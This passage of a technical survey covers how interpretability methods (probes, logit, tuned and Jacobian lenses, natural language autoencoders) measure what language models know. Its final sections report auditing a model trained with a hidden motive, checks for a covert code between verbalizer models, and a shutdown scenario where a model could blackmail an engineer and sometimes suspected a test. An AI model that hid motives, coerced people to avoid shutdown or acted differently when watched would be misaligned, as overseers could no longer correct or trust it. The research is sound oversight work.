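"No" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false, and "?" means that the algorithm cannot determine the answer. Halpern and colleagues call the older notion implicit knowledge.

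One of their examples is a computer that keeps sending a message until the recipient acknowledges it. Before the acknowledgement arrives, the sender may receive information from a third computer that implies the recipient already has the message. The sender then implicitly knows that the message got through, but it keeps sending because its program only checks for acknowledgements. To predict its behaviour, we need to know what its program checks for.

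Halpern and colleagues require the algorithm that answers a question to be part of the agent's own state. Without this requirement, an agent would count as knowing the answer to any yes-or-no question, because it could run a program that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No", and one of them would be right. A trained probe does not meet the requirement. It shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but the researcher found that algorithm using labels, and the network may contain nothing like it.

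Algorithmic knowledge is closer to belief than to knowledge unless the algorithm is sound, meaning that its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. Language models are not sound. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, treat a fallible algorithm's "Yes" as evidence for φ and point out that φ can remain improbable even after a reliable algorithm returns "Yes". Suppose an algorithm returns "Yes" for 99% of the true statements of some kind and for 1% of the false ones. If only one such statement in a thousand is true, a "Yes" raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 9%.

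When we apply the definition to a language model, the question φ has to be somewhere in the prompt, because the model has no separate input for it. We also have to decide where the data ends and the algorithm begins. Halpern and colleagues admit that there is often more than one way to do this. A cryptographic key, for example, could count as data or as part of the decryption procedure. In a network with many layers, we could draw the line after any of them.

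### Probes with the form of a component

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe measuring how much information a component could extract should have exactly the same form as that component. For the last layer of a language model, this gives a linear probe with a softmax, so they regard the usual argument for linear probes as a special case of their principle.

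They tested the principle on attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. A head computes a score for each pair of words and converts the scores into weights:

α_ij = (K r_i)·(Q r_j)

w_ij = exp(α_ij) / (sum of exp(α_ij′) over all words j′)

Here r_i is the activation at word i, and K and Q are matrices that the model learned in training. To get from weights to grammar, Pimentel and colleagues treated w_ij as the strength of a grammatical link between words i and j. The links in a sentence form a tree, and they gave each possible tree the probability

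q(tree) = (product of w_ij over the tree's links) / (the same product, summed over all possible trees)

The language model was frozen, and new matrices K and Q, the same size as the model's own, were trained to make the correct trees as probable as possible. The decoder family V therefore contains everything that a head of this form could compute with any weights. Calculating a tree's probability requires a sum over all possible trees, which a theorem about counting trees gives without listing each one.

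The three models they tested are several years old. Using a large neural network as the decoder, they estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The table shows how much of that information the attentional probe extracted.

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
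| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The older structural probe extracted at most 23 bits. In the version tested, K equals Q, which forces the score from word i to word j to equal the score from j to i. Real attention heads don't have this restriction, so the older probe underestimated what a head could extract. The attentional probe did not find most of this syntax in an untrained model with BERT's architecture, so training had made that syntax available.

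Pimentel and colleagues then put BERT's own K and Q into the same formula, and none of BERT's heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. So although a head could extract 28 bits of syntax, no single head in BERT does, at least in this form. BERT might still use syntax by distributing the computation across several heads, but Pimentel and colleagues leave that question open.

The architectural bottleneck principle measures what a component could extract with the best weights it might have had. This is an upper limit on what the component does extract with its actual weights, so the principle overestimates what some networks extract. If networks A and B have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, a probe with the form of their second layer gets the full 1 bit about the product from both, even though A never does the multiplication. To avoid crediting A with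 that multiplication, we have to keep A's actual weights.

### Why the score stops depending on the layer

Suppose we do keep them. Let X_l be the activations at all positions after layer l, with X_0 as the input, and let T_l be the function that layer l computes, so that X_l = T_l(X_(l−1)). The network has L layers. On the last layer we allow some family of readouts R, such as linear probes. A decoder for layer l runs the remaining layers with their weights fixed and then applies a readout:

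V_l = { r ∘ T_L ∘ … ∘ T_(l+1), for r in R }

The symbol ∘ means "applied after". Running the remaining layers on X_l always produces X_L, so a readout receives the same input whichever layer we started from:

H_(V_l)(Y|X_l) = inf over r in R of E[ −log r[X_L](y) ] = H_R(Y|X_L)

A blind guess does not involve the activations, so H_(V_l)(Y) = H_R(Y). Subtracting gives

I_(V_l)(X_l→Y) = I_R(X_L→Y) for every l from 0 to L

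Usable information is therefore the same at every depth. If a linear probe on the last layer gets 0.8 bits about whether a sentence is false, this measure assigns 0.8 bits to the first layer too, and to the prompt before the network has processed it. Counting a layer as part of the data instead of the decoding algorithm makes no difference, just as a message is equally readable whether we count the key as data or as part of the procedure.

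The measure is still stricter than one that allows any decoder, because it counts only what the readouts in R can extract from the last layer. It is a sensible measure of what the whole network knows about a given input, but it cannot show that any particular layer knows it.

The proof needs the activations at every position, because attention heads in later layers read other positions too. If we have the activation at only one position, we can't run the remaining layers until we fill in the others, and the score depends on what we fill in.

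We could instead retrain the later layers. Let G_k be the set of functions that layer k could compute with any weights, and let

U_l = { r ∘ g_L ∘ … ∘ g_(l+1), for r in R and each g_k in G_k }

Take any decoder f in U_l. Applying the real layer T_l and then f gives a decoder for the layer before, and it belongs to U_(l−1) because T_l is one of the functions in G_l. The closure argument then gives

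H_(U_(l−1))(Y|X_(l−1)) ≤ H_(U_l)(Y|X_l)

If both families make equally good blind guesses, usable information cannot rise with depth, so it is highest at the input. The only difference from the original argument is that the family now shrinks at each layer. Measured scores might still rise with depth, because longer decoders are harder to train well on limited data. Retraining everything from the input onwards produces a new network for the task, so the score measures what the architecture could learn rather than what this network learned.

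This result still holds if we limit how far retraining can move the weights, although the decoders can then extract less information. Leaving T_l unchanged stays within any such limit, so the same proof works. The attentional probe is an exception only because its family of decoders is too small. A single head on layer 6 generally can't reproduce layer 7 followed by another head, so the probe's score can rise with depth. In the experiments by Pimentel and colleagues, the score was highest in the middle layers.

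### When the decoder is a single function

The strictest option is to drop the readouts too and take the network's own output as its answer, so that V contains a single decoder f. Unless f ignores its input, V lacks the optional ignorance that Xu and colleagues require, so the score can be negative. We also have to choose a baseline, and the natural one is the best guess made without seeing f's input.

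Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and a model always gives a probability of 0.9 to the wrong answer. Its average loss is 3.3 bits and a blind guess has a loss of 1 bit, so the model's score is −2.3 bits. Yet we can always work out the right answer from the model's output. A readout that swapped the two answers would have a loss of 0.15 bits and a score of 0.85 bits.

Whether this model knows which statements are true depends on whether we allow that readout. A linear probe on the output could learn the swap, and its accuracy would then indicate near-perfect knowledge. In Halpern and colleagues' terms, the model has an unsound algorithm and many false beliefs. Adding constant guesses to V would restore optional ignorance and raise the score from −2.3 to 0, but the model would then look merely ignorant. The negative score is more useful to someone who has to rely on the model's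 answers.

### Replacing the later layers with a linear map

We can get scores that differ between layers by replacing the later layers with something simpler. A simpler decoder can't do all the computation of the layers it replaces, so an earlier layer's score no longer automatically includes the results of that computation. The most common decoders of this kind are called lenses, and they turn a middle layer's activation into a ranked list of tokens.

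The logit lens, from 2020, applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This is reasonable near the end of a transformer, because each layer only adds to a running total. It works badly in earlier layers, where the network may represent the same concept in a different direction. The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map and constant term for each layer, trained so that the result matches the model's final output probabilities.

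Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes its linear map from the network's own derivatives. Let h_(l,t) be the activation at layer l and position t, and let h_(final,t′) be the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian ∂h_(final,t′)/∂h_(l,t) is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final activation changes as coordinate j of the earlier one changes. The lens uses its average:

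J_l = average of ∂h_(final,t′)/∂h_(l,t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_l h) )

W_U is the unembedding, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. Setting J_l to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, though their lens already beat the other two with only ten passages.

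In a single prompt, the Jacobian reflects both the model's general tendency to output a word and the concept's role in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts leaves the general tendency. Averaging over later positions captures words that the model may output eventually but not next. Nanda gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up "basketball" as soon as it reads "Jordan", several words before it has to output the word.

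### Why derivatives give different answers from regression

A small example shows why the Jacobian and tuned lenses can disagree. Suppose coordinate m of an activation is 2 in the 10% of prompts that are about Mars and 0 in the rest. The later layers pass m on unchanged, and it becomes the final score for the word "Mars". They also compute ReLU(2m − 2), which becomes the final score for "red". That score is also 2 in prompts about Mars and 0 in the rest.

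A straight line fitted to predict the "red" score from m has a slope of 1 and no error. A lens built this way gives "red" and "Mars" the same score of 2, although the network has computed only Mars so far at this layer. The derivative of the "red" score is 2 in prompts about Mars and 0 elsewhere, and its average is 0.2. An averaged Jacobian therefore gives "Mars" a score of 2 and "red" a score of only 0.4.

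The fitted line overstates what the layer contains here, because it includes something that a later layer works out. Nanda's commentary makes the same point in general terms. Regression predicts what the last layer will probably contain, given what this layer contains. A derivative measures which outputs a tiny increase in one concept would make more likely, and such an increase is usually too small to activate later steps. The tuned lens is trained to match output probabilities rather than final activations, but its training also rewards predicting what later layers will compute.

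The three lenses behave roughly as this predicts. One prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but produced meaningless fragments before the 58% point.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens recovered these steps most reliably in all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them, including multi-step factual questions. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing in two sets. However, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network. Choosing a lens by how well it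 predicts the model's output would therefore favor the one that recovered the intermediate steps least reliably.

### Tests of the Jacobian lens

Most tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the activation's components along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the answer that fit the new intermediate concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

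Another test compared the lens with a more conventional probe. The probe's direction for each intermediate concept was the average activation over prompts that implied the concept, minus the average over all the concepts. Each direction was split into a part that a combination of 25 lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the model's answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the concept was also prevented from re-entering the lens directions in later layers.

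This is the best evidence that the lens matches what the network's later layers read more closely than an ordinary probe does. A probe can identify a concept correctly while relying mostly on parts of the activation that the model hardly uses to answer the question.

Only some of what a model does depends on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest ones at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model was still about as good at classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions as before.

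A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model say the passage was in French, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. If "knows" means "uses for this output", reading "Spanish" off the lens overstates what the model knows in the continuation task, even though the model clearly knows Spanish and is using it.

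Outside evidence is mixed so far. Nanda's commentary includes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. The tests on multilingual prompts and typing errors replicated, and swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The tests on poetry and arithmetic did not replicate, and Nanda thinks this may be because of mistakes in the replication or the weaker model. On multi-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better. The questions may have been too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose directions are already related, so this test doesn't show that Qwen used the intermediate step.

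Nanda is nonetheless convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. Some false positives may come from loose association. After Claude read just the word "shark", its lens readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean".

### What the lenses miss

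The lenses can only name concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to combine, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. Patrick Butlin and his co-authors note in the external commentary that "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a token while "sheepdog" has none. The concepts that the lens finds in a model therefore depend partly on how the model's developers divided text into tokens. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda and his students found these tokens in the lens output when the model read ambiguous sentences. They suspect that English-language models have the same concept but no single token that would reveal it.

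A list of words also leaves out how the concepts fit together. If the lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", it does not show whether the model has connected the number to the spider. In roughly the first third of the network, the readout is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the lens fails to read those layers or they contain nothing the model could put into words.

Dimofte, Bau and colleagues found a case where the lens is clearly stricter than a probe (*Model Internals Speak Volumes*, 2026). They studied two models that reasoned in writing about how to cross a grid. They cut the reasoning off at various points, made the model choose up, down, left or right, and used that choice to label the activation at that point. The table shows how well three decoders predicted the choice from one layer, measured by balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the four directions).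 Guessing gives 0.25.

| Decoder | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, highest-ranked direction | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| Linear probe | 0.800 | 0.503 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.860 | 0.621 |

The labels are the model's own answers, so we know that the network could produce them at that point if prompted. From the lens alone, GPT-OSS-20B would seem to have almost no information about which direction it would choose. However, the network could also use all the earlier positions when it answered, so the result does not prove that it got the direction from the activation that the lens decoded. The lens output did indicate that the model was dealing with directions, though not which one it would choose, and probes predicted the choice more accurately where the lens gave more probability to direction words as a group.

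### Knowledge that another prompt would bring out

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work by Gurnee and colleagues, describes the lens as a search for what Claude "could talk about, if asked". Some of their experiments suggest it finds less than that. In one, Claude read a passage whose next word was an adjective. When told to predict the next word, Claude produced an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared near the top of the lens readout. When told to name the next word's part of speech, Claude answered correctly, and "adjective" or a related word appeared at three positions in the passage.

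Line lengths gave a similar result. Claude can break lines of text at about the right width, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. The lens showed no numbers while Claude did this. When asked for the length of a line, Claude answered "46", and the lens showed numbers at twenty positions. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65", but the same swap did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

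In both experiments Claude was using the information, but the lens showed it only when the prompt called for it in words. It would be too strict to conclude from the first readout that Claude did not know the part of speech or the line length.

The instruction came before the passage and changed the activations, so without the instruction, the activations might have lacked the answer. Putting the question after the passage would avoid this problem, because Claude computes each activation only from the text so far. The passage's activations and their lens readouts would then be the same whatever question followed. If Claude could still answer correctly, its later layers would be getting the answer from activations in which the lens had shown nothing relevant.

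This suggests a larger decoder family, in which we keep the network's weights fixed but allow any follow-up question. It fits the definition of algorithmic knowledge well, since the question takes the place of φ. It is also less strict than a lens, because the later layers can process the question as they normally would. But a prompt can contain instructions as well as questions. A capable language model that had never multiplied two particular numbers would do so if prompted to, and we would again credit it with work it had not done. We would have to limit the prompts, for example to short questions that do not include a method for finding the answer.

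Fine-tuning raises the same problem. A model might be unable to report something under any ordinary prompt, yet report it reliably after a little further training on other examples. If the decoder is the model's original later layers, or a lens built from the original weights, the model would not count as knowing it before this training. That seems too strict if the training was brief and the model then answers correctly about unrelated cases. But with enough training, the later layers can learn to compute the property, as in the second depth result. Using fine-tuning as a decoder therefore requires the same controls as training a probe, such as fine-tuning an untrained copy of the network on the same examples.

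## Readouts in plain language

A probe can find only the property that its training labels describe, and a lens returns single tokens. A verbalizer is a language model, so it can describe an activation in ordinary sentences or answer questions about it.

The case for requiring a readout like this is mostly practical, since researchers don't have to decide in advance which properties to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired English translations of foreign prompts with untranslated responses. They doubt they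 would have known what to look for with a supervised method.

Overseers can also act on sentences without much further interpretation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. An auditor with a verbalizer found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without one, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

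However, a verbalizer has far more parameters than an ordinary probe and contains a lot of information about the world. It may add facts that the target model doesn't have, and so overstate what that model knows. It may also understate the target model's knowledge by leaving out information that the model uses but that is hard to put into words.

### Patchscopes, LatentQA and activation oracles

Patchscopes is the simplest of these methods. It needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target model:

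1. Run the target model on a text and store the activation at the last token in some layer.
2. Run the verbalizer on a short prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replace one of its activations with the stored one.
3. Let the verbalizer continue the text.

If the two models differ, researchers first have to train an affine map from one model's activations to the other's. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, note that Patchscopes includes the logit lens and the tuned lens as special cases. They also write that researchers usually score Patchscopes by inserting the activation into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and counting a success if any of the resulting outputs contains the correct answer. The verbalizer therefore gets one attempt per layer.

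LatentQA is a dataset for training verbalizers to answer questions. Each example pairs activations from a conversation with a question whose answer researchers know from an instruction in that conversation. In one example, a user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the verbalizer has to describe how the assistant engages the user. The training method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, gives the verbalizer activations from every position in a layer, whereas Patchscopes gives it activations from only one position.

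Activation oracles answer questions too, but they are trained on a wider range of tasks, such as classifying texts and predicting the words around an activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers. When asked about a response to a request for ways to bypass electronic locks, one gave an unrelated reason about making a brand name memorable. A question can make this worse by suggesting a plausible answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian can guess "yes" without finding anything in the activation.

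### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder avoids this problem by asking no specific question. It consists of a verbalizer and a second model, the reconstructor, that tries to recover the activation from the verbalizer's text. It works as follows:

1. The target model reads a text, and researchers store its activation h at one token in one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network. They rescale h to length 1.
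2. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. A scaled version of h takes the place of one token's embedding in this prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z, made up of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy of the target model, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z but not the original text, and a trained affine map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate, AR(z).
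4. Training reduces the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Training can't start from plain copies of the language model, because the model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word and responds with nonsense when it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read many pieces of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage,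 the variance explained is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

The verbalizer then trains by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation h, and each explanation z receives a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖². Training makes the explanations with higher rewards more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the new explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. On the three Claude models in the study, the variance explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

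The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The two models could also develop a private code in text that looks normal. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their order and translated them into French. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

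They also tested whether the explanations had anything to do with the target model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two estimates, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

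h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough strength α, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". This worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit could have made the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan.

Another test avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its system prompt rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, the resulting edit to the activation made odd numbers more common than a random change did. This is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used to choose. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

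### Confabulation

Explanations from natural language autoencoders often contain made-up claims. When the target model read a text about Korean historical records, one explanation wrongly described the text as mentioning the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading explanations for themes and checking anything specific by other means.

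Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split each explanation into claims and compare each claim with the text that the target model had read. They also tested how much an explanation revealed about that text by asking a language model that saw only the explanation to choose the text's true continuation from ten candidates. The table gives percentages.

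| Target model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation's tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

An explanation can therefore be very informative even if most of its claims have no support in the text. For example, one text gave a performer's stage name and real name, and the explanation correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name but gave several wrong names. The error rates may also overstate how much is false, because a correct claim about what the model expects next could count as unsupported by the text so far.

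Reports differ on how training affects confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat on Claude models. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. The explanations also became more informative about the particular text, not just its topic. Since the two groups used different models and judges, both findings could be right. Neither group found that better reconstruction reduced confabulation.

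### Are verbalizers describing the target model?

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A verbalizer might answer correctly without conveying any privileged information, either because it has recovered the input text from the activations or because it learned the answer in its own training.

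They began with a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers. Each item has a subject, a relation and an object, such as the United States, its currency and the dollar, and the verbalizer has to name the object. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. In the table, "Trained" is a verbalizer trained on LatentQA, and the scores are shares of correct answers.

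| Question | Llama: trained | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: trained | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
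| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, the text-only baseline matched the trained verbalizer on Llama and beat it on Ministral. A good score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence of privileged information. This doesn't show that the verbalizers ignored the activations, which were their only source of information about the subject. On Llama, the trained verbalizer also did significantly better than the baseline on both questions about athletes.

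Next, Li and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer could be answering from the input text. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the target's activations at layer 15, then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the reconstruction and the question. When the reconstruction used the activations at every position, Llama averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbalizer on the same layer. Reconstruction from a single activation was less accurate, and Llama averaged about 0.31 with the best version. The full Patchscopes average was higher, at 0.38, but Patchscopes scored only 0.10 when it inserted a layer-15 activation into just one layer of the verbalizer.

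The earlier result on injectivity shows that activations almost always determine the prompt. This experiment shows that a trained model can recover enough of the prompt to answer the benchmark's questions. A correct answer on these tasks may therefore show only that the activations still contain the text.

### When the two models know different things

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target model on their biographies and interviews. Each person had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. In one version of this dataset, PersonaQA, the attributes fit stereotypes about the person's name. Another version shuffled them among the people, and a third used invented names and attributes. The table gives the average score over the six attributes.

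| Attributes | Which model learned them | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | Target | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | Target | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented | Target | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Invented, larger set | Both | – | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Invented, larger set | Verbalizer | – | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The trained verbalizer got 72% of the countries right when the countries fit the names, but only 3% when they were shuffled. When it read activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones, apparently because it was guessing from the names.

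The zeros in the third row don't prove that the verbalizers missed facts that were in the activations. The target could answer questions about these people, so the facts were in its weights. But a model may not retrieve someone's favourite food until it needs to, so the facts may have been missing from the activations that the verbalizers received. A linear probe trained on activations from the larger set averaged only 0.25 on people it had not seen, even though each attribute had at most ten possible values.

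The last row avoids this problem because the target had never learned the facts that the verbalizers gave. Both verbalizers still scored about as well as they did when the target also knew the facts. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, especially for Patchscopes, which had many attempts. Even so, someone who relied on these verbalizers would credit the target with facts it had never learned, which is the most direct evidence that a verbalizer can overstate what a target knows.

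### Whether reconstruction solves the problem

The reconstruction loss seems to discourage this kind of error. If an activation encodes that an invented person comes from one country and the verbalizer names another, the reconstructor's estimate of the activation should be worse. Training on questions and answers does not include this check.

But the loss doesn't favour privileged information over information about the input. The target computed h from the text, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that computed it. If the verbalizer could pass on the whole text, the reconstructor could in principle recover h almost perfectly, even though the explanation would contain only what the researchers already had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this input inversion. Their explanations sometimes quote the text, but can't always copy all of it, because explanations are limited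 to 500 tokens and some training texts are longer.

The reconstructor can also supply facts. If it has learned which country a person comes from, the verbalizer can give just the name and the reconstructor can fill in the country. An explanation can therefore leave out some of what the target model knows and still produce a good reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction rewards a text for identifying an activation, whether or not the text describes the activation's role correctly. Suppose an explanation says that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, a false claim could replace the second part, such as that the model is estimating the reader's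 social class, and the explanation would still score nearly as well.

The mathematics supports part of this argument. Because activations and estimates have length 1, the squared distance between h and an estimate u is 2 − 2h·u. Let μ(z) be the average of all the activations that could have led the verbalizer to write z. The best possible expected loss is then

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The reward therefore depends on how closely these activations cluster around one direction. A false statement can get a high reward if the verbalizer consistently uses it for similar activations, and a true statement can get none. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Learning that it is horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, so the best loss is 2 with or without this information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA,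 also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. It kept much of the gain in informativeness, and confabulation grew less than with the original loss.

In terms of usable information, variance explained measures how much the text helps to predict the activation, while a probe measures how much the activation helps to predict a property. High variance explained does not imply that the text's claims are true. A related system by Chalnev shows the difference. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's explanations were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the retrieval result mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked.

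Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for the reconstruction test by deleting claims from explanations. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the effect was noisy. Removing false claims related to the text also hurt more than removing unrelated false ones, which Šekrst and Geld take as evidence that reconstruction depends on how close claims are to the text, not on whether they are true. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

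The auditing test also doesn't show that the activation contained what the verbalizer's explanation described. The target model had learned about its hidden motive partly from synthetic documents describing fictional research from Oxford, and the explanations sometimes named that research. The documents were not in the autoencoder's own training data, but both halves of the autoencoder started as copies of the target and so had already learned from them. This matches the fourth row of the PersonaQA table, where both models have learned the facts. An auditor may not mind, because the verbalizer's knowledge of the research came from the target's training.

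A better test would use PersonaQA with an autoencoder built from a model that had never learned the invented facts. It should also use a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer, since two models trained together can adapt to each other's mistakes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines one score for reconstructors trained with the verbalizer and another for those trained separately. It also evaluates each claim by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

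### What words leave out

A verbalizer can also miss things that the target model clearly represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. In one scenario, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. Yet the explanations of tokens right next to those statements did not mention this suspicion. Someone who relied on those explanations would have wrongly concluded that the model had no such suspicion.

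In other evaluations, explanations mentioned a test when the model did not. Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became more common when researchers added to the activations a direction associated with being tested, and generally less common when they made the prompts more realistic. These results suggest that the autoencoder detected a real difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model might have represented only that the prompts looked artificial, without believing it was being tested.

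The choice of layer matters too. In the audit, explanations from just before the middle of the network mentioned the target's knowledge of flaws in its reward system. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned particular habits that resulted from this knowledge.

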